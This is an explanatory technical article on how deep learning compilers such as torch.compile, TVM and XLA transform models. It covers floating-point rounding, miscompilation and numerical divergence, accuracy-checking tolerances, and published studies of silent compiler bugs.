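# Deep learning compilers: how they change models, how they go wrong, and how to check the result

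## What a deep learning compiler does to a model

A deep learning compiler turns a neural network into fast machine code for a particular processor. People write the network in a framework, most often PyTorch or Google's JAX, as a series of operations on tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions). By default, PyTorch runs those operations one at a time, in the order the Python code reaches them, which is called eager execution. A compiler first collects the operations into a graph, then rearranges the graph and generates new code from it. The new code should compute the same function as the original, and it usually does, apart from rounding differences.

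General-purpose compilers such as GCC are poorly suited to neural networks. The university lecture *Deep Learning Compilers* (Khatchadourian, 2026) lists the reasons: the unit of work is a whole tensor operation, the source language is dynamic Python, and the target may be a GPU, a phone chip or a custom accelerator. Tuning every framework by hand for every chip would take too many engineers. A deep learning compiler therefore translates the model into an intermediate representation (IR), a form of the program that isn't tied to any framework or chip. Each framework then needs only a translation into the IR, and each chip needs only a translation out of it.

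### Where the speed comes from

A GPU carries out an operation by running a kernel, a routine written for that operation. Launching a kernel takes a little time, and each kernel reads its inputs from the GPU's main memory and writes its result back there. For simple operations, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. Khatchadourian's example is relu(x + b), which adds a bias b to x and then replaces negative values with zero. With two kernels, the first writes the sum to memory and the second reads it back. Operator fusion merges them into one kernel that does both steps while each number is still on the chip, so the GPU needs only one launch and one round trip to memory.

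Fitting the code to the hardware improves performance further. Even multiplying two 1024 × 1024 matrices has tens of thousands of valid implementations on a single GPU, which differ in how they cut the matrices into tiles, order the loops and lay out the data. Many compilers use autotuning to search among these implementations, either with a predictive model or by timing candidates on the device.

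How much this helps depends heavily on the model. Wen, Wang and Jiao (2026), in *Deep Learning Compilers*, timed five small synthetic graphs on one NVIDIA RTX A6000, both in eager mode and with torch.compile, PyTorch's own compiler. A chain of elementwise operations, which treat each number in a tensor separately, went from 1.101 to 0.134 milliseconds, 8.21 times faster. Its extra memory fell from 192 to 32 megabytes because most of the intermediate results no longer had to be stored in memory. A block built around layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread, ran 4.43 times faster. A two-layer network and an attention block gained almost nothing. Both spend almost all their time inside matrix-multiplication and attention kernels that experts have already tuned, so fusing the smaller operations around those kernels saves very little time.

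Compilation also makes the first call slower. The elementwise chain took 1.8 seconds on its first call and needed about 1,843 calls to make up that time; a convolution block needed 28,626. These figures come from inference in a single number format on PyTorch 2.3.1, which is much older than the 2.14 release of September 2026. They are a better guide to which kinds of graph compilation speeds up than to how much faster it would make a current model.

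### A small model, step by step

Take a network with two layers, close to the one in Khatchadourian's lecture:

```python
@torch.compile
def f(x):
    hidden = torch.relu(x @ w1 + b1)
    return hidden @ w2 + b2
```

The @ sign means matrix multiplication. Eager execution goes through five operations: multiply, add, clip, multiply, add.

**Capture.** The first line of the code has no effect until the program calls f. The first call triggers compilation, and the program waits for it to finish, according to *State of torch.compile for training (August 2025)*, a blog post by a PyTorch core developer (ezyang, 2025). TorchDynamo runs first. It hooks into the Python interpreter just before the function runs and reads the function's bytecode, the simple instructions into which Python translates source code. It steps through these instructions symbolically and records each tensor operation. For f,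 the result is a graph with five nodes, in a format PyTorch calls an FX graph.

The graph has no loops or branches. TorchDynamo unrolls loops, copies in the bodies of called functions, and, where an "if" depends on an ordinary Python value, records only the branch that the current call takes. When it reaches a line it can't handle, it makes a graph break, which means that PyTorch runs that line eagerly and compiles the code before and after it. A graph break raises an error only if the user sets fullgraph=True. For training, another component, AOTAutograd, works out the backward pass (the computation of gradients) ahead of time, so the compiler can optimise both the forward and backward passes.

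**Guards.** A graph recorded from one call may be wrong for the next. For example, if f contained a flag that switched the relu off, the graph would hold only the branch for the flag's value on the first call. PyTorch therefore stores the compiled code with guards, which are conditions it checks before using that code again, such as whether the flag's value and the input's number format and shape are unchanged. PyTorch runs the cached code if every guard passes and compiles again if one fails.

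Recompilation is usually triggered by changing sizes. By default, torch.compile assumes that every dimension is fixed. When one varies, the first recompilation tries to produce a version that represents the size as a symbol. Wen and colleagues measured the tradeoff with their elementwise graph at four new sizes. Compiling separately for each took 2.529 seconds in total. A single symbolic version took 0.757 seconds for the first size and under 0.2 milliseconds for each later one, but it then ran 3.2 to 10.8% slower than the specialised kernels. A program that keeps recompiling eventually reaches a limit, after which it falls back to eager execution by default, according to PyTorch's documentation of its compiler settings. Because of graph breaks and this fallback, a script that uses torch.compile may run partly uncompiled code, which an auditor needs to know before comparing "compiled" with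 "eager" results.

Guards add overhead to every call, and *Ways to use torch.compile* (ezyang, 2024) suggests that people serving models try the setting skip_guard_eval_unsafe when this overhead matters. Skipping guards is unsafe because code compiled for one case can then run on another without crashing, as can also happen when a guard is missing. PyTorch 2.14 added an experimental decorator, @dynamic_spec, that lets a model's author declare which dimensions may vary (PyTorch, 2026). The compiler then cannot silently specialise on the first size it sees for those dimensions, and code that branches on such a size produces an error instead of a guard and a recompilation.

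**Rewriting and fusion.** The graph goes to TorchInductor, the default backend. Like other deep learning compilers, it applies rewrite rules, each of which replaces a piece of the graph with another that should compute the same thing. Some are standard compiler optimizations, such as calculating constant expressions in advance, computing a repeated expression only once, dropping operations whose results are never used, and turning pow(x, 2) into x * x. TorchInductor then fuses operations, which means it combines them into one kernel. In f, the first addition and the relu can become one kernel, or they can run at the end of the preceding matrix multiplication kernel, which avoids reading the product back from memory. PyTorch 2.14 extended this second kind of fusion to a newer set of NVIDIA matrix kernels, whose earlier version had left the bias addition in a separate kernel.

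TorchInductor can time several implementations of a matrix multiplication, including NVIDIA's cuBLAS library and kernels written in the Triton language, and keep the fastest for the given matrix sizes. Two machines may therefore run different routines for the same line of Python.

**Lowering** means translating a program from a more abstract form to a more concrete one, and a compiler does it in several stages. TorchInductor writes GPU kernels in Triton, a language embedded in Python, and CPU kernels in C++. A Triton kernel for the addition and relu would handle one block of numbers at a time. It would work out which positions belong to the block, mask off any past the end of the tensor, load the values, add, clip and store. According to Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, the Triton compiler then produces the final GPU code,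 and GCC or Clang produces the final CPU code. By this point, the five operations of f have passed through Python bytecode, an FX graph, TorchInductor's own IR, Triton and machine code, and a mistake can enter at each change of form.

Other compilers follow the same general plan from different starting points. Google built XLA for its own TPU chips and later extended it to GPUs and CPUs. XLA compiles JAX programs, and TensorFlow programs on request, through an IR of high-level operations (HLO). Apache TVM, which began at the University of Washington, lowers a graph to an IR of explicit loops, relies heavily on autotuning, and supports an unusually wide range of hardware. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime uses ONNX, an exchange format that several frameworks can produce, as both its input format and its IR. TVM and ONNX Runtime both start from a graph that is complete before the model runs, so the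 risk of capturing running Python code incorrectly lies with the tool that exported the graph.

### Floating point

Many rewrite rules are true of real numbers, but computers use floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and a fixed-length fraction. The common 32-bit format, fp32, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 stored fraction bits. To save memory and time, most large models do much of their computation in one of two 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, which split their bits differently between exponent and fraction.

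The number of fraction bits determines the gap between neighbouring numbers. Representable numbers are evenly spaced between one power of two and the next, and the gap doubles at each power of two. bf16 has 7 fraction bits, so it divides the range from 16 to 32 into 2⁷ = 128 steps of 0.125 and can't represent any number between 20 and 20.125.

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored fraction bits | Gap just above 1 | Gap near 20 | Largest number |
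|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.016 | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.125 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

The hardware rounds the result of each operation to a number the format can hold, so grouping the operations differently can change the answer. In fp32, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because neighbouring fp32 numbers near 10²⁰ are almost nine trillion apart and adding 0.1 leaves 10²⁰ unchanged. Grouping the same terms as 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, because the bracket is exactly 0. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), although it is still commutative, since a + b always equals b + a.

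Neural networks compute many long sums, including one for each entry of a matrix product and one for each mean. An operation that combines many numbers into one, such as a sum, is called a reduction. A GPU speeds it up by splitting the numbers among threads and then adding the partial results. Different kernels split the numbers differently, so their results round differently. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), an official documentation page, says that mathematically identical computations may not give bitwise identical results. It also says that results may change between releases, between CPU and GPU, and between an item computed in a batch and the same item computed alone.

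A very small case of a compiler running into this comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*. They gave TVM a model with only two operators and looked at what came out. The compiler had fused the operators and worked out the constants in advance:

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0  →  0.1x + 0.2

The two sides are equal for every x in exact arithmetic, but they differ at x = 200 in bf16 with rounding after each operation. On the left, which is the original model, 0.1x gives 20. Adding 0.3 gives 20.3, which rounds to 20.25. Subtracting 0.1 gives 20.15, which rounds to 20.125, and dividing by 1 changes nothing. On the right, which is the compiled model, 20 + 0.2 gives 20.2, which rounds to 20.25. The exact answer is 20.2, so the compiled model is more accurate here. At x = 100, both return 10.1875. In fp32, the results at x = 200 are also one rounding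 step apart, but that step is only about two millionths.

Fusion alone can have the same effect, with no change to the formula. In eager mode, every bf16 operation rounds its output to bf16 before the next one reads it. Inside a fused kernel, intermediate values can stay in fp32, and torch.compile omits the casts to bf16 and back, which ezyang calls redundant. The left-hand formula then also gives 20.25. Turning on emulate_precision_casts restores eager mode's rounding. XLA has a comparable setting that permits extra precision, and JAX turns it on by default.

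In fp32 the differences are usually tiny. In Wen and colleagues' five graphs, the eager and compiled outputs differed by at most 0.0000548 in the convolution block and by less than 0.000002 in the other four.

### Miscompilation and numerical divergence

A compiled model's output can thus differ from its source model's for two reasons. In a miscompilation, the compiled code computes something other than what the model specifies. For example, it may take the branch for a flag's old value or overwrite a tensor that a later operation still needs. In numerical divergence, both versions carry out the same mathematics, and their results differ only because of rounding or precision. If both versions ran in exact arithmetic, the two formulas above would agree for every x, but the outdated branch would still be wrong.

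PyTorch's developers make much the same distinction. In his 2024 post, ezyang reserves the right to pick a different matrix-multiplication algorithm or drop conversions between formats. He separately warns that the compiler has bugs, some of which can stop a training run from converging. Users have to accept the changes he reserves the right to make, but should report the bugs. Li and colleagues followed the developers' distinction when they studied 116 confirmed bugs that made torch.compile return wrong outputs without any crash or warning. They left out reports that the developers had called expected behaviour.

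That line is open to argument, mainly because eager execution, the reference, is itself a rounded computation. When a model's code runs in bf16, the rounding after each operation can be seen as part of what the author specified or as a side effect of running the operations one by one. Skipping the rounding changes the program on the first view and is a harmless gain in accuracy on the second. PyTorch's own components don't settle the question, because they handle precision differently. *Inconsistent precision between PyTorch's built-in backends for the same device*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, describes a matrix multiplication with 16-bit inputs that eager mode and TorchInductor computed in fp32. A debugging backend that captures the graph but skips TorchInductor computed it in 16 bits and converted the result afterwards.

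The size of a disagreement is also a poor guide to whether something is wrong. According to the documentation page on accuracy, a computation near the limits of its format can give a finite number on one backend and infinity on another because the two add things up in a different order. That is the largest possible difference, yet it would vanish in exact arithmetic. In a forum thread, *Torch.compile _softmax in MultiheadAttention does not return same value as eager*, a user found that all 25,600 output values had changed, by up to 0.43, and asked whether this was a bug. Someone who reproduced the large gap found only the expected small mismatches after switching off dropout, which zeroes random activations during training. The compiled and eager modes had probably drawn different random numbers, in which case neither output was wrong and rounding had little to do with the gap.

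A failed accuracy test doesn't always show whether the compiler is at fault. In 2026 the image model MobileNetV2 failed PyTorch's accuracy check when trained in fp16 on an AMD MI350X, though it passed in bf16 and fp32. The failure came from gradients close to zero. PyTorch's commit *Enable emulate_precision_casts for mobilenetv2_100* made the compiler copy eager mode's rounding for that model, and the check then passed. The commit is consistent with either a compiler fault that was worked around or a test that was too strict for fp16.

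A stricter approach would remove the need for judgement. PyTorch (2026) suggests, in an essay on PyTorch as a "reference language", keeping plain PyTorch code as the specification of a training step and checking the optimised version against it, either bit for bit or by comparing the structure of the two graphs. In a bit-for-bit check, any difference counts as a failure, whatever its cause. Code compiled by torch.compile with its default settings is not guaranteed to pass such a check.

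## Deciding what counts as a correct compilation

Anyone who tests a compiled model must first decide which differences count as failures. In the small TVM example, the bf16 result was 20.125 before compilation and 20.25 after. These results fail a test for identical bits but pass one that uses PyTorch's default tolerance for bf16. If the number were the top class's score and the next-best class scored 12, the results would also pass a test that compares only predicted classes.

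### Equal outputs and equal decisions

Chen and colleagues, who built that example, define three criteria for a classifier. M is the original model, C is the compiled one, and X is the set of possible inputs. Each model returns one score per class, and argmax picks the class with the highest score.

- Semantic equivalence: M(x) = C(x) for every x in X.
- Decision equivalence: argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every x in X.
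- Observable decision equivalence: argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every x in a finite sample of X, usually a random one.

Each criterion implies the next. Chen and colleagues consider semantic equivalence nearly impossible in floating point. Testers cannot check decision equivalence on every input, so they use a sample.

The same researchers tried this on torch.compile (from PyTorch 2.0), TVM and ONNX Runtime. They ran each compiler on three image classifiers (a small ConvNet, a VGG network and a ResNet34), for both an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU. For each of the 18 combinations, they ran 100 random test images through the original and the compiled model. In every combination, the compiled model's output differed from the original's on at least one image, but the predicted label never changed.

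The size of those deviations is less clear. The paper gives their logarithms, from −6.42 to −11.31, and treats them as base-10, which would put the smallest deviation near 10⁻¹¹. If the models ran in fp32, that is implausibly small for scores of ordinary size, since neighbouring fp32 numbers just below 1 are already 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If the logarithms are natural, the deviations would range from 0.0016 to 0.000012, which is closer to what Wen and colleagues measured on their five graphs.

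A hundred images is also a small sample. If 3% of all images changed label, a sample of 100 would still show no change about one time in twenty. Most random test images are also easy, with one class scoring far above the rest. When Chen and colleagues searched for inputs with nearly tied scores, they found label changes in 31 of 100 popular public models.

Decision equivalence also ignores confidence. A classifier's top probability can fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the label, but a system that sends uncertain cases to a human would treat that case differently. For a language model, matching the argmax is only enough for greedy decoding. A model that samples its next token uses all the probabilities, so any change in them can affect the output.

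### When rounding can change a decision

Let z₁ be the highest logit (class score) in the original model, z₂ the second highest, and g = z₁ − z₂ the gap between them. Suppose compilation moves each logit by at most d. In the worst case the leader falls by d and the runner-up rises by d, which leaves a gap of

(z₁ − d) − (z₂ + d) = g − 2d.

If g is greater than 2d, the top class stays ahead of every other class. If g equals 2d, the top two classes can at worst tie, and they can swap only if g is less than 2d. A small gap doesn't guarantee a swap, because errors that push both logits the same way leave the gap almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues use a rougher rule, that the prediction may change once the deviation d exceeds the gap. This rule doesn't cover swaps that can happen when the gap is between d and 2d.

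For fp32, let d = 0.0000548, the largest difference in Wen and colleagues' graphs. The top two labels can then swap only if their scores are within 0.00011 of each other. Suppose "cat" scores 8.31420 and "dog" scores 8.31412. If compilation lowers the first by 0.00005 and raises the second by the same amount, they become 8.31415 and 8.31417, and the label changes to "dog". Pairs this close are rare. If gaps ranged evenly from 0 to 10, about one input in 91,000 would have such a pair, and a test on 100 images would almost certainly include none.

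In bf16, every logit between 16 and 32 is a multiple of 0.125. If compilation can move each logit by one step, as it did in the TVM example, then d = 0.125 and any gap up to 0.25 is at risk. "Cat" could go from 20.25 to 20.125 while "dog" goes from 20.125 to 20.25. If the two logits start two steps apart, the same moves produce a tie, and the label depends on how argmax breaks ties. With the same distribution of gaps as before, about one input in 40 is at risk. Converting the logits to fp32 afterwards doesn't help, because the rounding has already happened.

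A tester can therefore learn more by recording the gap between each input's top two logits, and the largest change d in any logit after compilation, than by counting matching labels. An input whose gap exceeds 2d would keep its label under any rounding that changes each logit by at most d. But d is measured on a sample, and a new input may produce a larger change.

### Behavioural, numerical and bitwise alignment

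In training, a small error can affect every later step, so comparing final predictions would catch it too late. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a debugging system for training runs at ByteDance, distinguishes three levels at which two runs can agree.

Behavioural alignment means that overall results, such as accuracy or the loss curve, stay statistically consistent. Checking for it can reveal a fault that noticeably worsens those results, but gives little help in finding the operation responsible. The check can also miss changes that cancel out. If compilation changes 50 answers from right to wrong and 50 others from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, even though decision equivalence has failed 100 times.

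Numerical alignment compares the tensors themselves and accepts small differences. The usual test is

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|

where a is the output under test and b is the reference. The absolute tolerance, atol, matters most near zero, and the relative tolerance, rtol, sets an allowance that grows with b. PyTorch's *torch.allclose* applies the formula to every element, with defaults of rtol = 0.00001 and atol = 0.00000001 for all number formats. The function assert_close, in PyTorch's *torch.testing*, uses the same formula with defaults that depend on the format. Its atol is 0.00001 for both fp32 and bf16, while its rtol is 0.0000013 for fp32 and 0.016 for bf16. A single rounding changes a bf16 number by at most about 0.4%, so that rtol leaves room for four of them in the same direction. The fp32 one leaves room for about 22.

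Three comparisons show why these numbers are hard to choose. The first comes from Zhou and colleagues, who describe a production run on about a thousand GPUs. A timing fault in the kernel that computes embedding gradients corrupted a few rows. At step 3081, the loss was about 4.4 and differed from that of a correct run by 0.00001. A compiler didn't cause this fault, but a tester comparing compiled and eager losses could see the same difference. The second is the TVM example. The third is an invented miscompilation that divides by 127 when averaging 128 numbers, so a mean of 20 becomes 20.157, which bf16 stores as 20.125.

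| Comparison | Difference | allclose allows | assert_close allows | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss near 4.4, fp32 | 0.000010 | 0.000044 | 0.000016 | Real fault |
| 20.25 against 20.125, bf16 | 0.125 | 0.00020 | 0.32 | Harmless rounding |
| 20.125 against 20, bf16 | 0.125 | 0.00020 | 0.32 | Real fault |

With its default tolerance, allclose accepts the corrupted loss and rejects the harmless rounding. The bf16 defaults of assert_close accept both the harmless rounding and the wrong divisor. No tolerance can separate those two cases on this one number, because both are off by exactly one bf16 step. A tester would have to look at many elements together, since dividing by 127 pushes every mean away from zero, whereas rounding errors usually go in both directions.

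The amount of legitimate rounding also varies with the input. In fp32, (0.1 + 1000) − 1000 gives 0.099976, an error about a thousand times larger than that of (0.1 + 1) − 1. A fixed tolerance has to allow for the test input with the most rounding error, which makes it too loose for inputs with less, often by a factor of ten according to *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026). The paper's tool repeats the computation in fp64 (a 64-bit format with 52 stored fraction bits) and tracks an error bound for each value, which gives every output element its own range of acceptable results. In one mode, the range covers the worst case, provided the tool's assumptions about the kernel's precision hold. In the other, a correct output falls within the range with high probability, so an output outside it isn't certain to be wrong.

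Bitwise alignment requires tensors to match exactly in both the forward and backward passes, so there is no tolerance to choose, and the first mismatch shows where the two runs diverge. In the run with the corrupted gradients, the losses were identical at step 3080 and different at step 3081. Zhou and colleagues also tested their system on 20 production bugs with a tolerance instead of exact matching and without the settings that make runs repeatable. This version identified the same operation as the full system for 10 bugs at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and for 7 at 10⁻³. The drop from 20 to 10 may be due as much to the missing settings as to the tolerance, but only the looser tolerance explains the further drop to 7.

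Exact matching makes sense only when both runs use the same starting weights, data order and random numbers, and their libraries add numbers in the same order. The comparison must also use tensors that every faithful version of the model produces, such as the output of a layer normalisation, because a fused kernel never writes out its intermediate values. Zhou and colleagues allow the two runs to fuse operations differently, but only if both follow the same precision rules. torch.compile breaks that condition by default when it skips bf16 rounding, so a mismatch between eager and compiled bf16 code is weak evidence of a bug. Exact matching is better suited to comparing repeated runs of the same compiled code. A match shows agreement only on the inputs that both runs processed, and two runs with the same bug can still match exactly.

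### Choosing the reference

Eager execution is the usual reference, and comparing against it shows whether compilation changed the results, but it is a poor standard of accuracy. Eager mode and PyTorch's debugging backend can compute the same product at different precisions, as reported in the forum post *Inconsistent precision between PyTorch's built-in backends for the same device*. Even an fp32 model may not use full fp32, because convolutions on recent NVIDIA GPUs use TF32 by default, which reads only the first 10 fraction bits of each input, according to PyTorch's page on numerical accuracy. The rounding in such a reference can be far coarser than assert_close's relative tolerance for fp32.

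PyTorch's own benchmark checker avoids some of this by running the model a third time, in fp64. The code in *Update accuracy checking for nan, floats (#108202)* measures how far the eager and compiled results each lie from the fp64 result, as a root-mean-square error over the whole tensor. It then applies a multiplier, initially 2, so the compiled result may be only somewhat less accurate than the eager one. This should prevent a compiled model from failing because it is more accurate than eager mode, but PyTorch's *benchmark* commit #107375 describes a Llama model that failed in low precision even though its compiled output was closer to fp64 than its eager output. The checker skipped the fp64 comparison whenever the reference output wasn't labelled fp64, and this model converted its output to another format before returning it.

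Averaging over a tensor can also hide a serious error. Suppose a tensor has a million elements and eager mode's root-mean-square error is 0.001. If the compiled version has the same rounding errors plus one element that is wrong by 1, its root-mean-square error rises only to 0.0014, well under twice eager mode's.

Less rounding can also make a result worse. A post on PyTorch's developer forum, *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, gives a function that computes exp(x × scale − x × scale). Eager mode returns the correct answer, 1, but the compiled version returned infinity. The cause was a fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding at the end. The compiled code rounded one copy of the product and not the other, so the subtraction left the rounding error instead of zero. When the product is near ten billion, neighboring fp32 numbers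 are 1,024 apart, so the rounding error can be as large as 512, and e⁵¹² is too large for fp32.

This counts as numerical divergence, but no user would accept infinity in place of 1. The post proposes turning the instruction off for most kernels. A reply argues that the fault lies in code that relies on two copies of a product cancelling exactly, not in the instruction.

### When the reference is wrong

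Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, reported two numerical faults in functions that almost every model uses, in JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow alike. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by dividing each e^z by the sum of them all. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability q that the model gives to the correct class, and its gradient for that class's logit is q − 1. To avoid overflow, frameworks first subtract the largest logit from all of them. When the correct class has the largest logit, this gives

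q = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

where the margin m is the correct class's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of e^z over all the other classes. For a large enough margin, e⁻ᵐ is so small that adding it to 1 changes nothing. The computed q is then exactly 1 and the gradient exactly 0, when it should be about −e⁻ᵐ. The other classes keep their small positive gradients, so the gradients no longer sum to zero as they should.

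*Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Maaz, 2026) derives the margin m at which this fault begins. In a format with b significant bits (the stored fraction bits plus an implied leading 1), a number below 2⁻ᵇ disappears when added to 1. The fault therefore starts at m = b ln 2, about 5.5 in bf16, 16.6 in fp32 and 36.7 in fp64. With logits of 9, −9 and −9 and the first class correct, the margin is 17.3, so the standard fp32 functions return zero for both the loss and the correct class's gradient. The true values are about 0.00000003 and −0.00000003.

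Comparing compiled code with eager code won't normally reveal this, because both use the same formula. An fp64 run would reveal it in this example, but fp64 has the same fault at margins above 36.7. The error is hundreds of times smaller than assert_close's absolute tolerance for fp32. It can still matter, because optimisers such as Adam divide each gradient by a running average of its size, which magnifies tiny gradients. Barron and colleagues trained a small network on a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights). When the margin reached the fp32 threshold, test accuracy fell from 61% to 23%. With a corrected loss function, the same network went on to reach 85%. This was a toy task, and the researchers say that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

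Their other fault appears when a student model learns to copy a teacher's probabilities. If the two models' logits are equal, the gradient should be zero, but the frameworks compute the two sets of probabilities through slightly different operations, which leaves a small nonzero gradient. In bf16, a student that began as an exact copy of its teacher drifted away from it and lost accuracy.

Maaz found both faults again without a reference run, by testing two properties that follow from the mathematics. The gradients of each softmax output must sum to zero, and a student identical to its teacher must get a zero gradient. The testing library Hypothesis generated up to 10,000 random inputs for each property. In fp64, the logits 0 and 37 broke the first property in PyTorch, and 0 and 1 broke the second.

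The same tests then found a fault in the first published version of Barron and colleagues' correction, which returned NaN ("not a number") gradients when all logits but one were effectively minus infinity. This happens routinely in language models, where the first token can attend only to itself, and PyTorch's standard softmax handles it correctly. Barron and colleagues have since fixed the code, and think an AI agent introduced the mistake while simplifying the code for the paper. Property tests can also miss faults. A function that gave every class the same probability, whatever the input, would satisfy both properties.

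A compiler that faithfully reproduces a flawed softmax has compiled the program correctly. If a rewrite rule replaced the flawed softmax with an accurate one, the results would improve, but a bitwise comparison with eager mode would fail. Testers need to check separately whether the compiled program matches the original and whether its results are accurate, because a single pass rate for "accuracy" mixes the two.

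In his July 2026 PyTorch essay, PyTorch developer Edward Yang (ezyang) proposes keeping plain code as the agreed specification of a training step. He points out that kernel authors already test their fast kernels against plain versions. PyTorch normally derives the backward pass automatically, which hides most of the computation from anyone trying to optimise it. Yang suggests having a language model write out the forward and backward passes explicitly, then optimising that copy and leaving the plain version unchanged.

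When the fast version fuses operations that the reference keeps separate, a developer adds a plain version of the fused operation to the reference so that the two remain comparable. For the TVM example, the developer would write 0.1x + 0.2 into the specification, explicitly choosing its rounding. Someone still has to judge whether the new formula is an acceptable replacement, but only for one short expression instead of a whole model. Yang doesn't claim that the recipe suits everyone, and it doesn't protect against mistakes in the reference itself. Until somebody corrected the softmax fault in the specification, the verifier would reject production code that computes the gradient correctly.

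## The kinds of miscompilation and how each arises

Most of the silent bugs that users have found in torch.compile are true miscompilations and have little to do with rounding. The fullest record comes from Li and colleagues, who searched PyTorch's public bug tracker for closed reports that mention torch.compile and were filed between April 2023 and April 2025. They sorted the 2,542 results by hand. Of these, 581 were feature requests or calls for help, 379 concerned something other than torch.compile, and 1,329 described crashes, memory leaks or other faults that didn't affect the outputs. The other 253 reported wrong outputs. Li and colleagues dropped 93 that the developers had not confirmed, 34 duplicates and 10 with no clear cause or fix, which left 116 bugs.

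Li and colleagues group the bugs by the part of the compiler at fault. Operator-related bugs make up 37.9%, memory-related bugs 33.6% and graph-related bugs 19.8%. The remaining ten bugs involve precision, compiler settings or outside libraries.

| Group | What goes wrong | Bugs | Typical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Capture loses part of the program | 18 | Python features other than tensor operations |
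| Graph | PyTorch reuses an outdated graph | 5 | Repeated calls while the model's state changes |
| Operator | The compiler breaks an operator down wrongly | 21 | Unusual parameters, or a particular sequence of operators |
| Operator | The compiler generates faulty low-level code | 23 | One operator with extreme or boundary inputs |
| Memory | An in-place change reaches the wrong data | 25 | In-place change to a tensor that shares memory |
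| Memory | The code misreads a tensor's memory layout | 14 | Operators that rearrange a tensor in memory |
| Other | Precision, settings, outside libraries | 10 | Varies |

### Losing part of the program during capture

TorchDynamo's graph holds only tensor operations, so anything else in the Python program that affects the result can get lost during capture. Li and colleagues' example uses a dispatch mode, a PyTorch feature that, while on, intercepts operations and can replace them with others. The program computes x + x for x = 3 inside a mode that turns every addition into a multiplication. The right answer is 3 × 3 = 9, but the compiled model returned 6 because its graph still held the addition.

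In nine of the 18 capture bugs, TorchDynamo didn't properly trace custom code, such as a function for which the user had written the gradient by hand. In four, torch.compile silently left a feature it couldn't handle out of the graph instead of falling back to eager execution. The other five came from overly aggressive optimisation. In one of these, torch.compile deleted a call to torch.manual_seed because the program never used its result, even though the call also sets the seed for the random numbers that follow.

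Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this first stage on its own in *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*. They collected 123 TorchDynamo bugs from reports dated between June 2024 and June 2025, each with a linked fix. User-defined classes were involved in 32 of the bugs, and containers such as lists and dictionaries in 16. A Python class can define its own equality test in a method named \_\_eq\_\_. In one bug, torch.compile ignored this method when the program tested whether two objects were unequal. It used Python's built-in comparison instead, and the output was wrong.

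In a second case, a list initially holds the input x, and a loop applies each layer of the model to the last item in the list and appends the result. In ordinary Python, the second layer therefore works on the first layer's output. TorchDynamo used an outdated copy of the list, so the second layer would receive x instead.

Most capture bugs are easier to spot than these. Of the 123 bugs, 88 caused a crash, 7 a timeout and only 28 a difference in behaviour. But the fixes tend to be narrow. Yuan and colleagues describe a fix for one mishandled exception that left two other reports with the same root cause unresolved. They also used an AI model to write 170 new tests based on the known causes, and 23 of them exposed failures in PyTorch 2.10. Developers had confirmed 15 of the 23 as bugs when the study appeared. A release note that lists a capture bug as fixed is therefore weak evidence that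 similar programs are safe.

### Reusing code that no longer fits

Guards are supposed to stop PyTorch from running a cached graph under conditions it wasn't compiled for. According to *Inside torch.compile Guards* (Jain, 2025), PyTorch keeps a list of compiled versions of each function, each with its own guards. On every call, it goes down the list and runs the first version whose guards all pass.

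Li and colleagues give an example of a missing guard in a model with a counter that goes up by one at each call. The model uses the counter to pick an entry from the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, so six calls should return the entries in order. The compiled model returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, so a test that made only four calls would have passed. The guards did not track the counter, and the last two calls reused a graph built for an earlier value.

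Normally, torch.compile treats an integer attribute of a model as fixed and guards its exact value, so a counter like this one should cause a recompilation at every call until PyTorch reaches its recompilation limit (eight by default). This is slow but gives the right answer, and PyTorch's developers chose to err in this direction. Jain shows that a model with one layer normalisation and two additions gets nearly thirty checks, including one on a small constant inside the normalisation that users almost never change. He argues that an extra recompilation is much easier to diagnose than a silent error from an invalid graph.

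Users can remove this protection with an option named guard_filter_fn. In Jain's test model, which has many nested layers, checking the guards took about 0.9 milliseconds per call, and using the option to drop every guard on the model's attributes brought that close to zero. This carries the same risk as skip_guard_eval_unsafe, so anyone auditing a compiled model should search its code for both.

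Only five of the 116 bugs were of this kind, but Ge, Qian and colleagues (2026) searched specifically for them in *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers*. They collected 135 reports about PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow and the Chinese framework MindSpore. In 26 of these, something the compiler had kept from an earlier call made a later call go wrong. PyTorch accounted for 21, JAX for four and TensorFlow for one. Ge and colleagues reproduced all 26. In 17, the compiler reused code after the conditions for using it no longer held. In the other nine, the code was still usable but ran with old values or structures.

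In the simplest case, two functions have the same code structure, but one adds its inputs and the other multiplies them. A program calls the adding function with 6 and 3 and gets 9. It then calls the multiplying function with the same numbers and gets 9 again instead of 18. The compiler had reused the code for addition, and its guards evidently didn't check which operation the function would apply. After the researchers cleared the compiler's stored state, the second call returned 18.

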